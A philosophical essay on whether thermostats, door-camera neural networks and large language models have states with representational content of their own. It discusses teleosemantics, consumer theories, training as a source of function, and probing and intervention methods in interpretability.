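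In Peter Schulte's biological example, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, releases the hormone vasopressin when the blood becomes too concentrated, and vasopressin makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. We could say that vasopressin represents the blood as too concentrated. Butlin argues that we learn just as much from saying that high concentration causes the release of vasopressin, that vasopressin causes the kidneys to save water, and that this is what vasopressin is for. His objection therefore doesn't rest only on how odd it sounds to call a spark a message.

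### Ramsey's demand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that the first question, which he calls the job description challenge, is more pressing. According to Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026), an answer must say in causal or mechanical terms what a state does that makes it function as a representation. The state's content must also matter to how the system uses it. Calling a state a representation should lead us to expect certain things of it, as calling an organ a pump does.

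Ramsey denies that a state meets this demand just by responding reliably to something. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but we wouldn't say its job is to represent them. He calls such states "relay switches", which describes a thermostat's strip almost literally.

*Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of Ramsey's book, compares such representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, a solid sphere kept the stars in position as they circled the earth. When Copernicus proposed that the earth turned, the stars no longer needed holding in place, but he and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey thinks many newer theories of the mind have kept representations in the same way. He imagines a purely mechanical theory of some mental ability. It would presumably mention internal states that respond to particular inputs, and on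 one popular view those states would automatically represent the inputs. That makes a theory without representations almost impossible to conceive, although the claim that minds use representations was supposed to be one that could turn out false. As Sprevak explains, Ramsey thinks cognitive science could redescribe most of these states as causal relays or dispositions and carry on much as before.

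*Representation Re-construed* answers Ramsey by proposing that people ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This proposal may describe how scientists talk, and it would exclude the thermostat for anyone who doesn't think of it as an organism. But it doesn't identify anything missing from how the thermostat uses its strip.

### Tracking the room and not just the metal

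A person walking away from you casts a smaller and smaller image on your retina but doesn't seem to shrink. Psychologists call this size constancy, and there are similar constancies for shape, colour and motion. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that these constancies mark the difference between perceiving the world and merely registering what reaches the senses. On his view, perception represents a thing as the same despite significant variations in the stimulation it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that Kim Sterelny had already made a similar objection to Millikan's theory in 1995.

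Sterelny and Schulte explain why constancy might matter. A piping plover that sees a predator near its nest performs a display to draw the predator away. The light reaching the plover's eyes depends on the predator's distance, its angle and the time of day. "It saw a predator" explains the display in all these cases, whereas a list of the light patterns would leave out what they have in common. Schulte therefore requires a process whose function is to produce the signal when some distant condition holds, and which does this by responding to a range of different stimuli that each indicate that condition.

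A bimetallic strip fails this test. Heat may reach it from the air, the sun or a lamp, but the strip responds only to its own temperature. An open window or a frosty night may make the room cold, but both affect the strip in the same way. So by this standard the strip doesn't represent the room, and it isn't in error when a lamp beside it warms it.

Now suppose a thermostat has three sensors in different corners of the room and goes by the middle reading. The room is at 16 °C, and a lamp heats one sensor to 30 °C. The middle reading is still 16 °C, so the heater runs. (If the thermostat went by the average, about 20.7 °C, it would switch the heater off.) The thermostat would enter the same state if the lamp were next to either of the other sensors, or if there were no lamp. Two lamps next to different sensors could still make the middle reading too high, and the thermostat would then misrepresent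 the room's temperature rather than merely be warm in two places.

If design can give a process the function that Schulte requires, this thermostat plausibly passes his test. Some doubt remains because the Stanford Encyclopedia calls his 2015 account of constancy mechanisms "rather sketchy", though it says he gave a more elaborate one in 2021. Burge, by contrast, says that constancy can't serve as an independent criterion for perception and representation, because he explains it in terms of them. He also regards representation as a basic psychological kind that we can't reduce to anything simpler, so adding sensors to a device may not be enough to make it represent anything.

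Ward raises the further difficulty of how different two stimuli must be to count as varied. Moving an object one millimetre further away changes the stimulus slightly, and if such differences counted, even the earliest stages of sensation would qualify as representations. We could choose which differences matter based on the purpose of the explanation, but Ward notes that the same state might then be a representation in one context and not in another.

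### The honeybee

Butlin argues that a signal can be a representation without any constancy. When honeybees smell a familiar flower in the hive, they may fly to a place where they know that flower grows. Butlin assumes that the state a bee enters when it smells chrysanthemum responds only to one particular mixture of chemicals at the antennae, so its response is as simple as the strip's response to heat.

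But the bee uses this state in a complicated way. The scent alone doesn't explain where the bee goes, since the bee must also remember where the chrysanthemums are. Other things can prompt the same flight, and the bee can change its behaviour if the flowers stop providing nectar. Butlin concludes that the state is a representation because of how the bee uses it. Burge might not accept the example, because he thinks smells usually don't involve representation.

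Butlin considers two simple ways to say what is special about the bee. One is that a consumer must be able to respond to the same signal in different ways. His counterexample is the silk tree, whose leaves fold at night because a chemical acts on channels in the joint at the base of each leaf. If the tree could also make a second chemical that blocked the channels and kept the leaves open, the joint would respond to the folding chemical in two ways, but it would be as passive as before.

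Another possibility is that the consumer must be able to do the same thing in response to other signals. As a counterexample, Butlin imagines a second organ that detects concentrated blood and releases a hormone similar to vasopressin. The kidneys could then save water in response to either hormone, but vasopressin would act on them just as it does now, so it would be no more a representation than before.

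Ward defends a view similar to the first idea for directive states, which shape what a system does and don't just carry information about the world. A state in a monkey's motor system can produce grasping through different finger movements, depending on the object and where the hand starts. Ward counts such a state as a representation because it leads to one outcome through different behaviours. The silk tree isn't a counterexample, since its two responses lead to different outcomes, a folded leaf and an open one. The strip would fail Ward's test because it can start the heater only by closing the contact. Ward reaches the same conclusion about the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning arms linked to a valve. The angle of the arms doesn't represent how far the valve should open, because the arms can move the valve in only one way.

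### The separate mechanisms condition

Ants of some species rush towards the source of a chemical alarm signal. Butlin thinks the signal is a representation, even though the response is stereotyped, because an ant can turn and run for many other reasons. One part of the ant detects the alarm and another moves its legs. So we can explain how the ant runs without mentioning the alarm, and explain separately how it comes to run when running is appropriate. Butlin thinks representations are especially useful for this second kind of explanation.

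He turns this into a condition with two definitions. The *minimal sensitive mechanism* for a signal is the narrowest mechanism whose function involves behaving differently depending on whether the signal occurs. The *minimal generative mechanism* for a behaviour is the narrowest mechanism whose function is to generate an output that, in the right context, constitutes that behaviour. A signal meets the condition if these two mechanisms are separate for at least one behaviour it causes. They are separate if neither is a component of the other, although they may share parts and may both belong to a larger mechanism.

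In the silk tree, the channels respond to the chemicals and the whole joint moves the leaf. The channels are part of the joint, so the silk tree doesn't meet the condition. Butlin thinks that vasopressin probably fails it for the same reason, and that the spark fails it too.

He offers the condition as sufficient for representation, given that a signal has a producer and a consumer. He doesn't claim that it is necessary, and he leaves open whether a signal might instead qualify through constancy. Failing the condition would therefore not prove that a thermostat represents nothing. Because the mechanisms in his account can get their functions from design, we can apply it to a thermostat directly:

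1. The signal is the bend of the strip, and the behaviour is heating the room.
2. The minimal sensitive mechanism is the electrical contact, which has the job of passing current or not, depending on the bend.
3. The minimal generative mechanism seems to be the furnace, including its fuel valve and burner.
4. The furnace is not a component of the contact, so the strip's bend meets the condition if the contact is not a component of the furnace.

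The last step is the difficult one. Mechanisms depend on what their parts do, not on where the parts are, so it doesn't matter that the contact may be on a living-room wall and the furnace in the basement. If the furnace can start only when the contact closes, one could argue that the contact is part of what generates the heat, just as the channels are part of what moves the leaf.

But suppose the furnace also has its own switch in the basement. Someone can then start the furnace by hand without using the contact, so the contact looks like a separate mechanism, and the bend of the strip counts as a representation. (Turning the thermostat's dial by hand wouldn't show that the contact is separate, because the dial starts the furnace through the same contact.) If someone removed the basement switch, the bend would no longer count, even though the strip and the contact would work exactly as before.

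To avoid this result, Butlin could say that the contact is always separate, because the furnace burns whenever current reaches it, whatever the source. The switch in the basement would only make the separation easier to see. But the same reasoning applies to an earlier step in the pistol's firing. The flint and steel respond to the movement of the rod, while the powder and barrel fire the ball, and would do so whatever lit the powder. Neither pair is part of the other, so the movement of the rod would represent that someone had pulled the trigger, which is no more plausible than saying that the spark represents something to the powder.

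The manual switch is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the condition than to think the thermostat has representational content. Butlin himself has reservations about the condition, because whether a brain signal meets it can depend on which of the signal's effects we treat as the behaviour. For example, some activity at the front of the brain represents how rewarding an outcome would be. If we treat the action itself as the behaviour, there are two separate mechanisms, one that selects the action and one that carries it out, but if we treat a further calculation about which action is best as the behaviour, there may be no such separation.

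The comparison with the bee is more useful than the condition. Suppose a thermostat records how long the house takes to warm up each morning, and uses this record and the present temperature to set when the furnace starts, so that the house reaches 20 °C by seven o'clock. The furnace starts at 5:40 on a cold morning and at 6:20 on a mild one. The temperature reading alone doesn't explain the starting time, just as the scent alone doesn't explain the bee's flight. If the house is cold at seven, the reading may have been wrong, or the record may be out of date because someone has replaced the windows. It is useful to distinguish these errors, since the first is about the room and the second is about the house. To explain an error in a bimetallic thermostat, we need only say that the strip was warmer than the room.

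### Can a simple detector still represent?

A liberal about representation can accept all these differences but deny that they determine whether a state represents something. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, defends this view for detectors, which respond to one specific kind of stimulus and produce one specific effect. For example, some cells connected to a cricket's ears respond to the ultrasound that bats use to find prey. These cells activate a neuron called AN2, which makes the cricket steer away. Artiga thinks that activity in AN2 represents a bat.

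Among philosophers who accept that detectors represent, many regard them as a limiting case of representation. Millikan says they are representations "in the way zero is a number", which recalls McCarthy's comparison between a thermostat's beliefs and the numbers 0 and 1. Artiga disagrees. He argues that detectors do what we expect of any representation, since their content helps to explain behaviour, guides research, and can be false.

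To support the claim about behaviour, Artiga adapts Dretske's idea that content can explain why a connection exists. In crickets, AN2 activity came to cause steering because it occurred when bats were near, and crickets that steered away from bats survived. Dretske restricts such explanations to learned connections, partly because he doubts that natural selection can explain an individual animal's traits. Artiga replies that most philosophers no longer share this doubt.

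The thermostat's strip resembles a cricket's detector, because what it indicates explains why it is connected to the part it controls. Someone who assumes that the strip's job is to indicate the room's temperature will know to look for a nearby lamp when the house is cold. If having a designed function is enough to make error possible, the strip can also be wrong. The main difference is that Artiga's examples are living things, whose detectors natural selection has shaped.

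A liberal standard for use doesn't commit anyone to saying that thermostats have minds. Rupert leaves open whether detectors outside minds are representations. He argues that a detector becomes a *mental* representation only as part of a system that produces intelligent behaviour through distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from error. An ordinary thermostat has no such processes.

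Artiga's case for AN2 would be stronger if content explained something that function and correlation did not. We could say, without mentioning content, that AN2 fires when bats are near, that its function is to make the cricket steer away from them, and that crickets have this connection because it kept their ancestors alive. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes the general problem as distinguishing information that does important explanatory work from information that is "simply along for the ride". The information that a bat is near clearly helps explain what the cricket does, but it is less clear that we have to call that information content.

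### Content as the theorist's gloss

Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, holds that we can explain what a mechanism does without saying that it represents anything around it, even in the human visual system. An early stage of vision takes in the pattern of light on the retina and works out where brightness changes sharply. A scientific theory of this stage describes the mathematical function it computes, how it does so, and the facts about our surroundings that make the result useful, such as that sharp changes in brightness often occur at the edges of objects. In Egan's view, that is enough to explain how the mechanism helps us see, and saying that it "represents edges" is a gloss that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain.

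Egan imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states depend on the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that depend on shadows, and this also helps its owner see. A publisher asks for one textbook to sell on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", which include both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there wanted to know how they see edges. Neither "edges" nor "edgedows" is the more scientific description, and which is better depends on who is asking.

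Egan says that a structure's use is crucial, so we can't ascribe just any content to it. As on Shea's account, this rules out saying that the thermostat's strip represents humidity. But we could still say that the strip represents its own temperature, the room's temperature or the need for heat. These are usually correlated, so each description would help to explain how the thermostat keeps a room warm.

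Egan also thinks that a mechanism misrepresents only relative to a task. This explains why both descriptions of the strip in the lamp example seemed reasonable. Someone who wants to know why the family is cold can say that the strip misrepresented the room's temperature, while someone testing how the metal responds to heat has no reason to mention a mistake.

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) challenges Shea's claim that content captures real patterns. The same internal state can result from many different stimuli and lead to many different movements, and Shea thinks we miss what these cases have in common unless we relate the state to something distant, such as food. Egan agrees that the pattern is real but says we can describe it as a correlation between the state and the food. If she is right, the thermostat with three sensors has no better claim to having representational content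 than the single strip. Its state is more reliably connected with the room's temperature, but we can describe that connection without the word "represents".

Shea replies that anyone who accepts these patterns is arguing only about a label. Egan denies this because she thinks the patterns explain an animal's success and failure without appeal to content. She seems to be right at least about the bimetallic thermostat. The family was cold because the strip controls the heater and was warmer than the room. To add that something went wrong, we need to know what the thermostat was for, but we don't need to attribute content to the strip.

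In this report's terms, content that depends on an explainer's purposes is not a device's own, however elaborately the device uses its signals. Egan says much the same about the brain states described in computational theories. She still thinks that people's thoughts have content of their own, which cognitive science has yet to explain, and that a theory would make no progress by assuming that the brain's parts have such content.

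## Who gives a trained neural network's states their functions?

An engineer who builds a thermostat chooses the metal strip and decides what it will control. Nobody chooses what most parts of a trained neural network will do. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Engineers decide how many units there are and how to connect them, but a training procedure sets the weights, which determine what each unit responds to. So if a unit has the job of detecting something, it may be a job that nobody thought of giving it.

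### A door camera built twice

Suppose an engineer wants a camera that unlocks an office door when a face appears in its view. She first writes the rules by hand. Her program reduces each picture to 100 by 100 grey squares, then checks for two dark patches at the same height, and then for a wider dark patch below them. If it finds all three, the door opens. She meant the patches to be eyes and a mouth and gave each step its job, so the signals inside the program have assigned functions, as a thermostat's strip does.

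*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, says that much of the work in applying machine learning went into designing features by hand, which it calls labour-intensive. Trained networks form their own features, and *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) gives face detection as a famous example.

For her second version, the engineer collects 20,000 pictures, and helpers label each one "face" or "no face". She builds a network that takes the 10,000 grey values of a picture and produces a number p between 0 and 1, which should be high for faces. Its weights start out random. For each picture, the training procedure compares p with the label and calculates a loss, a score that is lower when p is closer to the right answer. A common choice is −ln p for a face and −ln(1 − p) for anything else. If the network gives a face 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, and if it gives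 0.8, the loss is about 0.22.

The procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. For a weight w between a unit and the final output, the change is

Δw = η(y − p)a

where a is the unit's activity, y is 1 for a face and 0 otherwise, and η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose η is 0.1 and the unit's activity is 0.5. If the network gave 0.2 to a face, the weight rises by 0.04. If it gave 0.7 to a picture of a coat stand, the weight falls by 0.035. A unit that is equally active for faces and coat stands therefore tends to gain little influence, while one that is active mainly for faces gains a lot. The procedure also works back through the earlier layers, adjusting the weights that determine what the unit responds to in the first place.

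After many thousands of training steps, one unit may respond to pairs of eyes. The labels didn't include eyes, so any such unit is there because responding to eyes reduced the loss. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a similar pattern in image classifiers generally, where early layers may work as edge detectors and later layers respond to parts of objects.

| Part of the door camera | Hand-written version | Trained version |
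|---|---|---|
| The task of opening for faces | The engineer chooses it | The engineer chooses it |
| The test of success | The engineer tries the camera out | The engineer chooses a score, and helpers supply the labels |
| What each internal signal responds to | The engineer decides | Training determines it, within the layout she chose |
| How much each signal affects the decision | The engineer writes it into the rules | Training sets the weights |
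| How high p must be before the door opens | Does not apply | The engineer decides |

A network's assigned task can conflict with what it learns in training. Suppose the helpers took all the pictures of faces in the lobby, under a lamp that leaves a bright spot on each forehead, and took the other pictures elsewhere. A unit that responded to bright spots would reduce the loss as well as one that responded to eyes. The camera would do well in training, but if the lamp broke, it would let no one in. It would then fail at its assigned task, although the unit would still respond to bright spots as it did in training. Griffiths's pigeon breeders similarly wanted speed but selected long tails.

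The function of such a unit may not be only to indicate bright spots, since indicating them reduced the loss only because they went with pictures of faces. The bacterium's magnets raised the same question, because they indicate north but were useful for finding mud. On some theories the unit represents a bright spot, and on others it represents a face, in which case it is wrong when the lamp shines on an empty doorway. Neither answer requires anyone to have thought about bright spots.

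### Designers, users and training as sources of purpose

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network's units and connections, but this doesn't answer her question. With a different training set, the same program could have learned to assess people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever argue that the content of an AI system's states depends partly on things outside the system, such as its causal history. They also explore the idea that this content depends on functions, which raises the question of where the functions come from.

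The functions of SmartCredit's states could come from several sources. The bank presumably wants to know who will repay a loan, but the programmers trained the network on millions of old cases and scored it by how closely it matched human credit assessors' judgments. Suppose those assessors marked down everyone from a certain district, including people who always paid their debts. Training would then keep weights that did the same. If the network gave a reliable borrower from that district a score of 550, the score would be wrong by the bank's standard but correct by the standard used in training. Users could also add another purpose without changing any weights, for example if the bank started using the scores to decide who should receive loan advertisements.

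Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace the functions of a network's states to training, which they describe as "a form of artificial selection", comparable to the natural selection that teleosemantic theories rely on. In their view, the function of a particular configuration of weights depends on how it helped to minimise the loss.

The parallel with natural selection is inexact, because evolution works on a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring, whereas training usually changes a single network a little at a time. Training is more like learning, which Dretske and Shea both accept as a source of functions, so the difference needn't weaken the argument.

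Another problem is that, according to Goldstein and Levinstein, weights have functions but activations, the temporary patterns of activity an input produces, represent things. When a new visitor comes to the door, the camera may produce a pattern that has never occurred before, so training can't have kept that pattern for what it did. But the pattern could get its function from weights that training kept for responding to eyes, just as a new pattern on a chameleon's skin gets its function from the mechanism that makes it.

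### Whose standard of success is it?

If training kept a unit because it responded to eyes, the unit has an acquired function, but that doesn't show it has content of its own, since people chose the score used in training. The engineer who thought his thermostat's strip responded to humidity was wrong about the strip, but his wish for a warm room still determined what counted as success. Similarly, the door camera's engineer never thought of a unit for eyes, but she decided that telling faces from other things would count as success.

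Wojciech Kryszak raises this problem in a comment on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that trained networks can have content that doesn't depend on our interpretations. He compares these networks with a PID controller, a device similar to a thermostat that adjusts the heating according to how far the room is from the set temperature, how long it has been off target and how fast the temperature is changing. Engineers tune the controller by adjusting three numbers until it works well. Kryszak points out that people judge success in both cases, and asks why it should matter that they understand the controller almost completely but fine-tune the network haphazardly.

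Training determines what the units in the camera's network respond to, whereas the designer of a PID controller decides before tuning that one signal tracks the present error and another its rate of change, and tuning doesn't alter this. But this difference shows only that people make fewer of the decisions about a network, since they still choose the standard it is trained to meet.

A mistake in training gives a better reason to distinguish them. Suppose the engineer's program reads the wrong column of her spreadsheet and trains the network on whether the flash went off instead of on the intended labels. The result is a good flash detector that nobody wanted, with a unit that responds to the hard shadows a flash leaves on a wall. The unit is there because responding to those shadows reduced the loss, and on a theory like Shea's, learning through feedback can be enough to give it a function.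 The standard of success then came from the training procedure rather than the engineer's purpose.

If so, her purpose may be no more important when the program reads the right column. Her purpose explains why the procedure used those labels, much as breeders' wishes explain which basset hounds had puppies. But the procedure would have kept the same units whatever she wanted, as long as the column contained the same numbers.

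An opponent can reply that the flash detector's units have no function, because a low loss doesn't benefit a network in the way that learning where to find food benefits an animal. On this view, reducing the loss counts as success only because people want the result, so when nobody wants it, the units have no functions. The reply's success depends on whether a function must benefit the system that has it. Selection theories needn't require a benefit, only that a thing is there because of what it or its predecessors did. People who think that functions must serve a system's own good will see little difference between the network and the thermostat.

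The case for content of their own is therefore stronger for the camera's internal units than for its output. The engineer connected the output to the lock and assigned it the function of indicating faces, which it has whatever happens in training. In the flash example, this assigned function conflicts with the output's acquired function. The eye detector has only an acquired function. Its case is still weaker than that of a hound's sense of smell, which had functions long before anyone bred hounds, because the network started from random weights and acquired everything through a procedure that people set up.

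Suppose the engineer has no helpers and uses a large existing network to label her pictures. Similarly, as Goldstein and Levinstein mention, other AI systems can replace people in rating a language model's answers. If the labelling network marks statues as faces, the door camera will learn to open for statues, even if no person has ever taken one for a face. The camera's standard is then not any person's opinion about the pictures. But people trained the labelling network too, and the engineer chose it because she trusted it to recognise faces. If a standard chosen by people makes a network's content derived, putting another network in between doesn't change that. If instead only the procedure matters, it makes no difference whether people or machines supply the labels.

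It would make more difference if the camera were scored by what happens at the door. Suppose it goes on adjusting its weights after installation, and the loss rises whenever the door opens and nobody walks through. The camera would gradually stop opening the door for statues, whatever the labels had been, because statues don't walk through. The engineer would still have chosen how to score the camera, but what happened at the door would determine whether it had succeeded.

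### Can training on text give a state a function about the world?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. Pre-training runs the model on passages from an enormous collection of text and adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on something more specific, such as ratings of its answers. Pre-training favours plausible continuations, and fine-tuning favours answers that people like. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that neither stage directly favours representing the world or the truth.

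In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) traced the resulting problem to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. Language models seem to be in a similar position. The paper argued that some of them avoid the problem, particularly those that developers have fine-tuned on human ratings, and that these models' internal states can have intrinsic meaning. It did not claim that the models understand anything or have minds.

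The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states two conditions in its abstract. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The 2023 abstract singled out models fine-tuned on human ratings, whereas the 2026 abstract makes the more general claim that language models can meet both conditions. The 2023 introduction also cited models' ability to learn a new task from their prompts. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument mainly on fine-tuning and, more tentatively, on text prediction itself.

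They think text can satisfy the first condition because the people who write it live in the world. A model's link to uranium goes through human authors, but so does most people's link to quarks. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose nearly every text about Napoleon in a model's training data says he was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. A state that links Napoleon with shortness will help the model predict the next word, so training will keep it. Training would have kept the same state if he really had been short, and it would have favoured a different one if the texts had called him tall. So a fact about texts seems to explain the state's survival.

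In pre-training, the loss depends only on the words that come next, so Napoleon's height can affect it only through what people wrote. A defender could compare the network to a frog, whose eyes respond to a fly only by responding to light, but the frog is fed by the fly itself.

Coelho Mollo and Millière find the argument from text prediction most plausible in domains with strict rules. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict the next move. But the rules and the list of moves together determine where the pieces are. A state that fits the moves must therefore be right about the board, whereas a state that fits the texts can still be wrong about Napoleon. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that the rules of such a game are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves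 are grammatical and others aren't. The example is therefore better evidence that states can have the function of tracking a game than that they can have the function of tracking rainstorms or elections.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, answers a related objection, that a model trained only to predict words must be insensitive to their meanings. The lists of numbers by which these models encode words have also proved useful for other tasks that depend on meaning, including translation, so the training task alone doesn't show that the encodings have nothing to do with meaning. This is a good reply to the view that the models handle only superficial patterns, but it doesn't show that training gave the encodings a function beyond prediction. A thing can be good for a task that isn't its function, as when a watch that doesn't keep time makes a good paperweight.

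### How much can fine-tuning change?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward argument starts from the fact that developers fine-tune chatbots to give accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. They think that if a state survives fine-tuning because the information it carries helps the model answer correctly, it has the function of carrying that information.

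Grindrod argues that language models are not plausible sources of mental intentionality, the kind of aboutness that thoughts have. He also points out that pre-training usually takes more computing power, time and money than any other stage of training. It is therefore doubtful that a comparatively small final stage could turn states about text into states about the world.

Whether fine-tuning gives a state a new function depends on whether the state would have disappeared or changed if it hadn't helped the model answer accurately. The size of the fine-tuning stage can't settle this by itself, because a trait can gain a new function without changing, as a basset hound's ears did when breeders began to keep them long for a different reason. If fine-tuning alters most of the weights only slightly, many states will survive because nothing disturbed them, and their survival won't give them a new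 function. The case for a new function is stronger when fine-tuning has visibly strengthened a state because answers that depended on it were correct.

A further problem is that an answer counted as "correct" in training may only match what the raters believe. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If the people who rate a model's answers think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will mark "Canberra" as wrong, and fine-tuning will favour states that lead to "Sydney". SmartCredit had the same problem, since its score depended on what the assessors thought and not on who repaid.

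This objection may prove too much, because it would also apply to a pupil who gets marks for saying what the teacher believes. No one would say that the pupil's belief about Australia's capital is really about the teacher's opinion. But the pupil can also use the belief outside school and correct it if it is wrong. A pupil taught that the capital is Sydney, for example, could discover the mistake when trying to visit parliament there. A model whose weights stay fixed after fine-tuning does not learn from its mistakes in this way. The raters' beliefs would matter much less if developers instead scored the model by running the programs it wrote and checking whether they worked.

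Coelho Mollo and Millière say that giving a model images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to be about the world. A model that takes in images, for example, may represent only patterns of pixels. But they also describe newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn jointly from images, language, and the robot's posture and movements. In these systems, training preserves at least some states because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in the right way.

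They add that what such states represent may not match any human concept. A unit in the door camera might respond to a combination of shadow and symmetry for which we have no word. We could then describe its content only roughly, but we could hardly say that the content came from the engineer's thoughts.

### From successful learning to representation

Machine-learning researchers routinely call a network's internal activity a representation. Landau and Keren explain that in this technical sense, any way a model encodes its data internally counts as a representation if the model can use it. The usage is harmless in engineering, but it makes it easy to assume that a network that has learned good representations must also represent things in the philosophers' sense.

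*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies to neural networks an argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Neural networks make accurate predictions about cases outside their training data. According to the adapted argument, this would also be a miracle if their internal structure didn't correspond at least approximately to things in the world.

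The philosopher Phillip Kieval opposes inferences of this kind. His 2026 chapter *Representation Learning Without Representationalism* gives an account of deep learning in science without representations. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) draw on it in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* to warn against inferring philosophical representationalism directly from the success of representation learning.

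The door camera shows why the warning is reasonable. Suppose that, with the lamp working, the camera recognises thousands of new people in the lobby. This can't be luck, so something in the network must correspond to something in the pictures. But the camera could do equally well whether the unit responded to eyes or to bright spots. This kind of correspondence is also just indication, the relation that smoke has to fire. To find out whether a state can be wrong, we need to know what it is for, and we can't learn that from a record of accurate predictions.

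When different networks develop similar internal patterns, some researchers take this as evidence that the networks are all approaching a representation of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity can't determine what a pattern represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks have more accidental correlations between their activity and other things. When Gröger and colleagues allowed for this, many of the apparent similarities disappeared.

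In another paper, *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) considers whether a network represents the phenomenon that scientists use it to study. He argues that general-purpose networks, built with few assumptions from scientific theory, fall short, partly because scientists who use them don't do the interpretive work that normally connects a model with its target. His question is about what a network represents for its users, so a network could fail his test and still have states with acquired functions, just as a frog's states can be about flies without being a scientific model of flies.

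Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, requires more than an acquired function. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from representations in a richer sense, and doubts that a process that produces the first automatically produces the second. A representation in the richer sense can be incorrect in a way that the system's own organisation recognises, not just in an observer's judgement. During the door camera's training, the loss measured its mistakes, but the loss was part of the training program on the engineer's computer. If she installs the camera with its weights fixed, it could open the door to the same statue every morning without anything in it registering the error.

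## Do a trained network's own processes use what its states carry?

Training may have given a unit in the door camera the function of responding to eyes. On a consumer theory such as Millikan's, however, the unit represents eyes only if its activity guides another part of the camera. Anyone who opens a thermostat can see what the strip controls. A network's connections show this less clearly, because a unit may be connected to every unit in the next layer and still make no real difference to any of them.

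Researchers test neural networks with probes and interventions, which correspond to two ways of testing a thermostat's strip. Using a probe is like measuring the strip's bend and working out the temperature, which shows that the bend carries information about temperature. This would work just as well with a strip lying in a drawer. An intervention is like pushing the strip with a finger. If the furnace starts, the circuit responds to the bend.

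### What a successful probe shows

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose the door camera's engineer wonders whether the middle layer of her network carries information about hats. She runs 2,000 pictures of faces through the network, records the layer's activity for each, and labels each record "hat" or "no hat". She trains a probe on 1,600 records and tests it on the other 400. If half the people wear hats and the probe labels 95% of the new records correctly, the layer carries information about hats.

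But the camera opens for faces with or without hats, so its later layers may not depend on information about hats. A hat changes the picture, which changes the activity, and training may simply have left that trace in place. The probe is a consumer of the activity, but the engineer attached it from outside. She uses the activity to detect hats much as someone uses a tree's rings to work out its age.

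Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether it is in a format that later processes could use, and whether those processes actually use it. The signals leaving your retina carry useful information about what you are looking at, but your brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to extract. Later processes may not use information even when it is useful and in a convenient format.

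They also use an example to show why information alone doesn't account for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image left to right reaches left for a cup on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, because the glasses flip everything in the same regular way. To explain her error, we have to consider how she uses the information.

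### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests. She divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier layers produce a pattern of activity h and the later layers turn it into an output. She then proposes that the activity represents a property Z if it meets three conditions:

1. **Information:** the activity carries information about Z.
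2. **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

A successful probe establishes only the first. The information that the activity carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

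where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we look at the activity and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the people wear hats, H(Z) is one bit. If the probe's average loss on new pictures is 0.3 bits, at most about 0.3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activity carries at least 0.7 bits of information about hats. A failed probe shows less, since a different probe might have succeeded.

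To test whether a network uses the information its states carry about some property, a researcher removes that information and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a language model that has to continue "the man with the children". Before the intervention, the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. If the model instead switched to "was" and still preferred the singular, the intervention must have disturbed something else.

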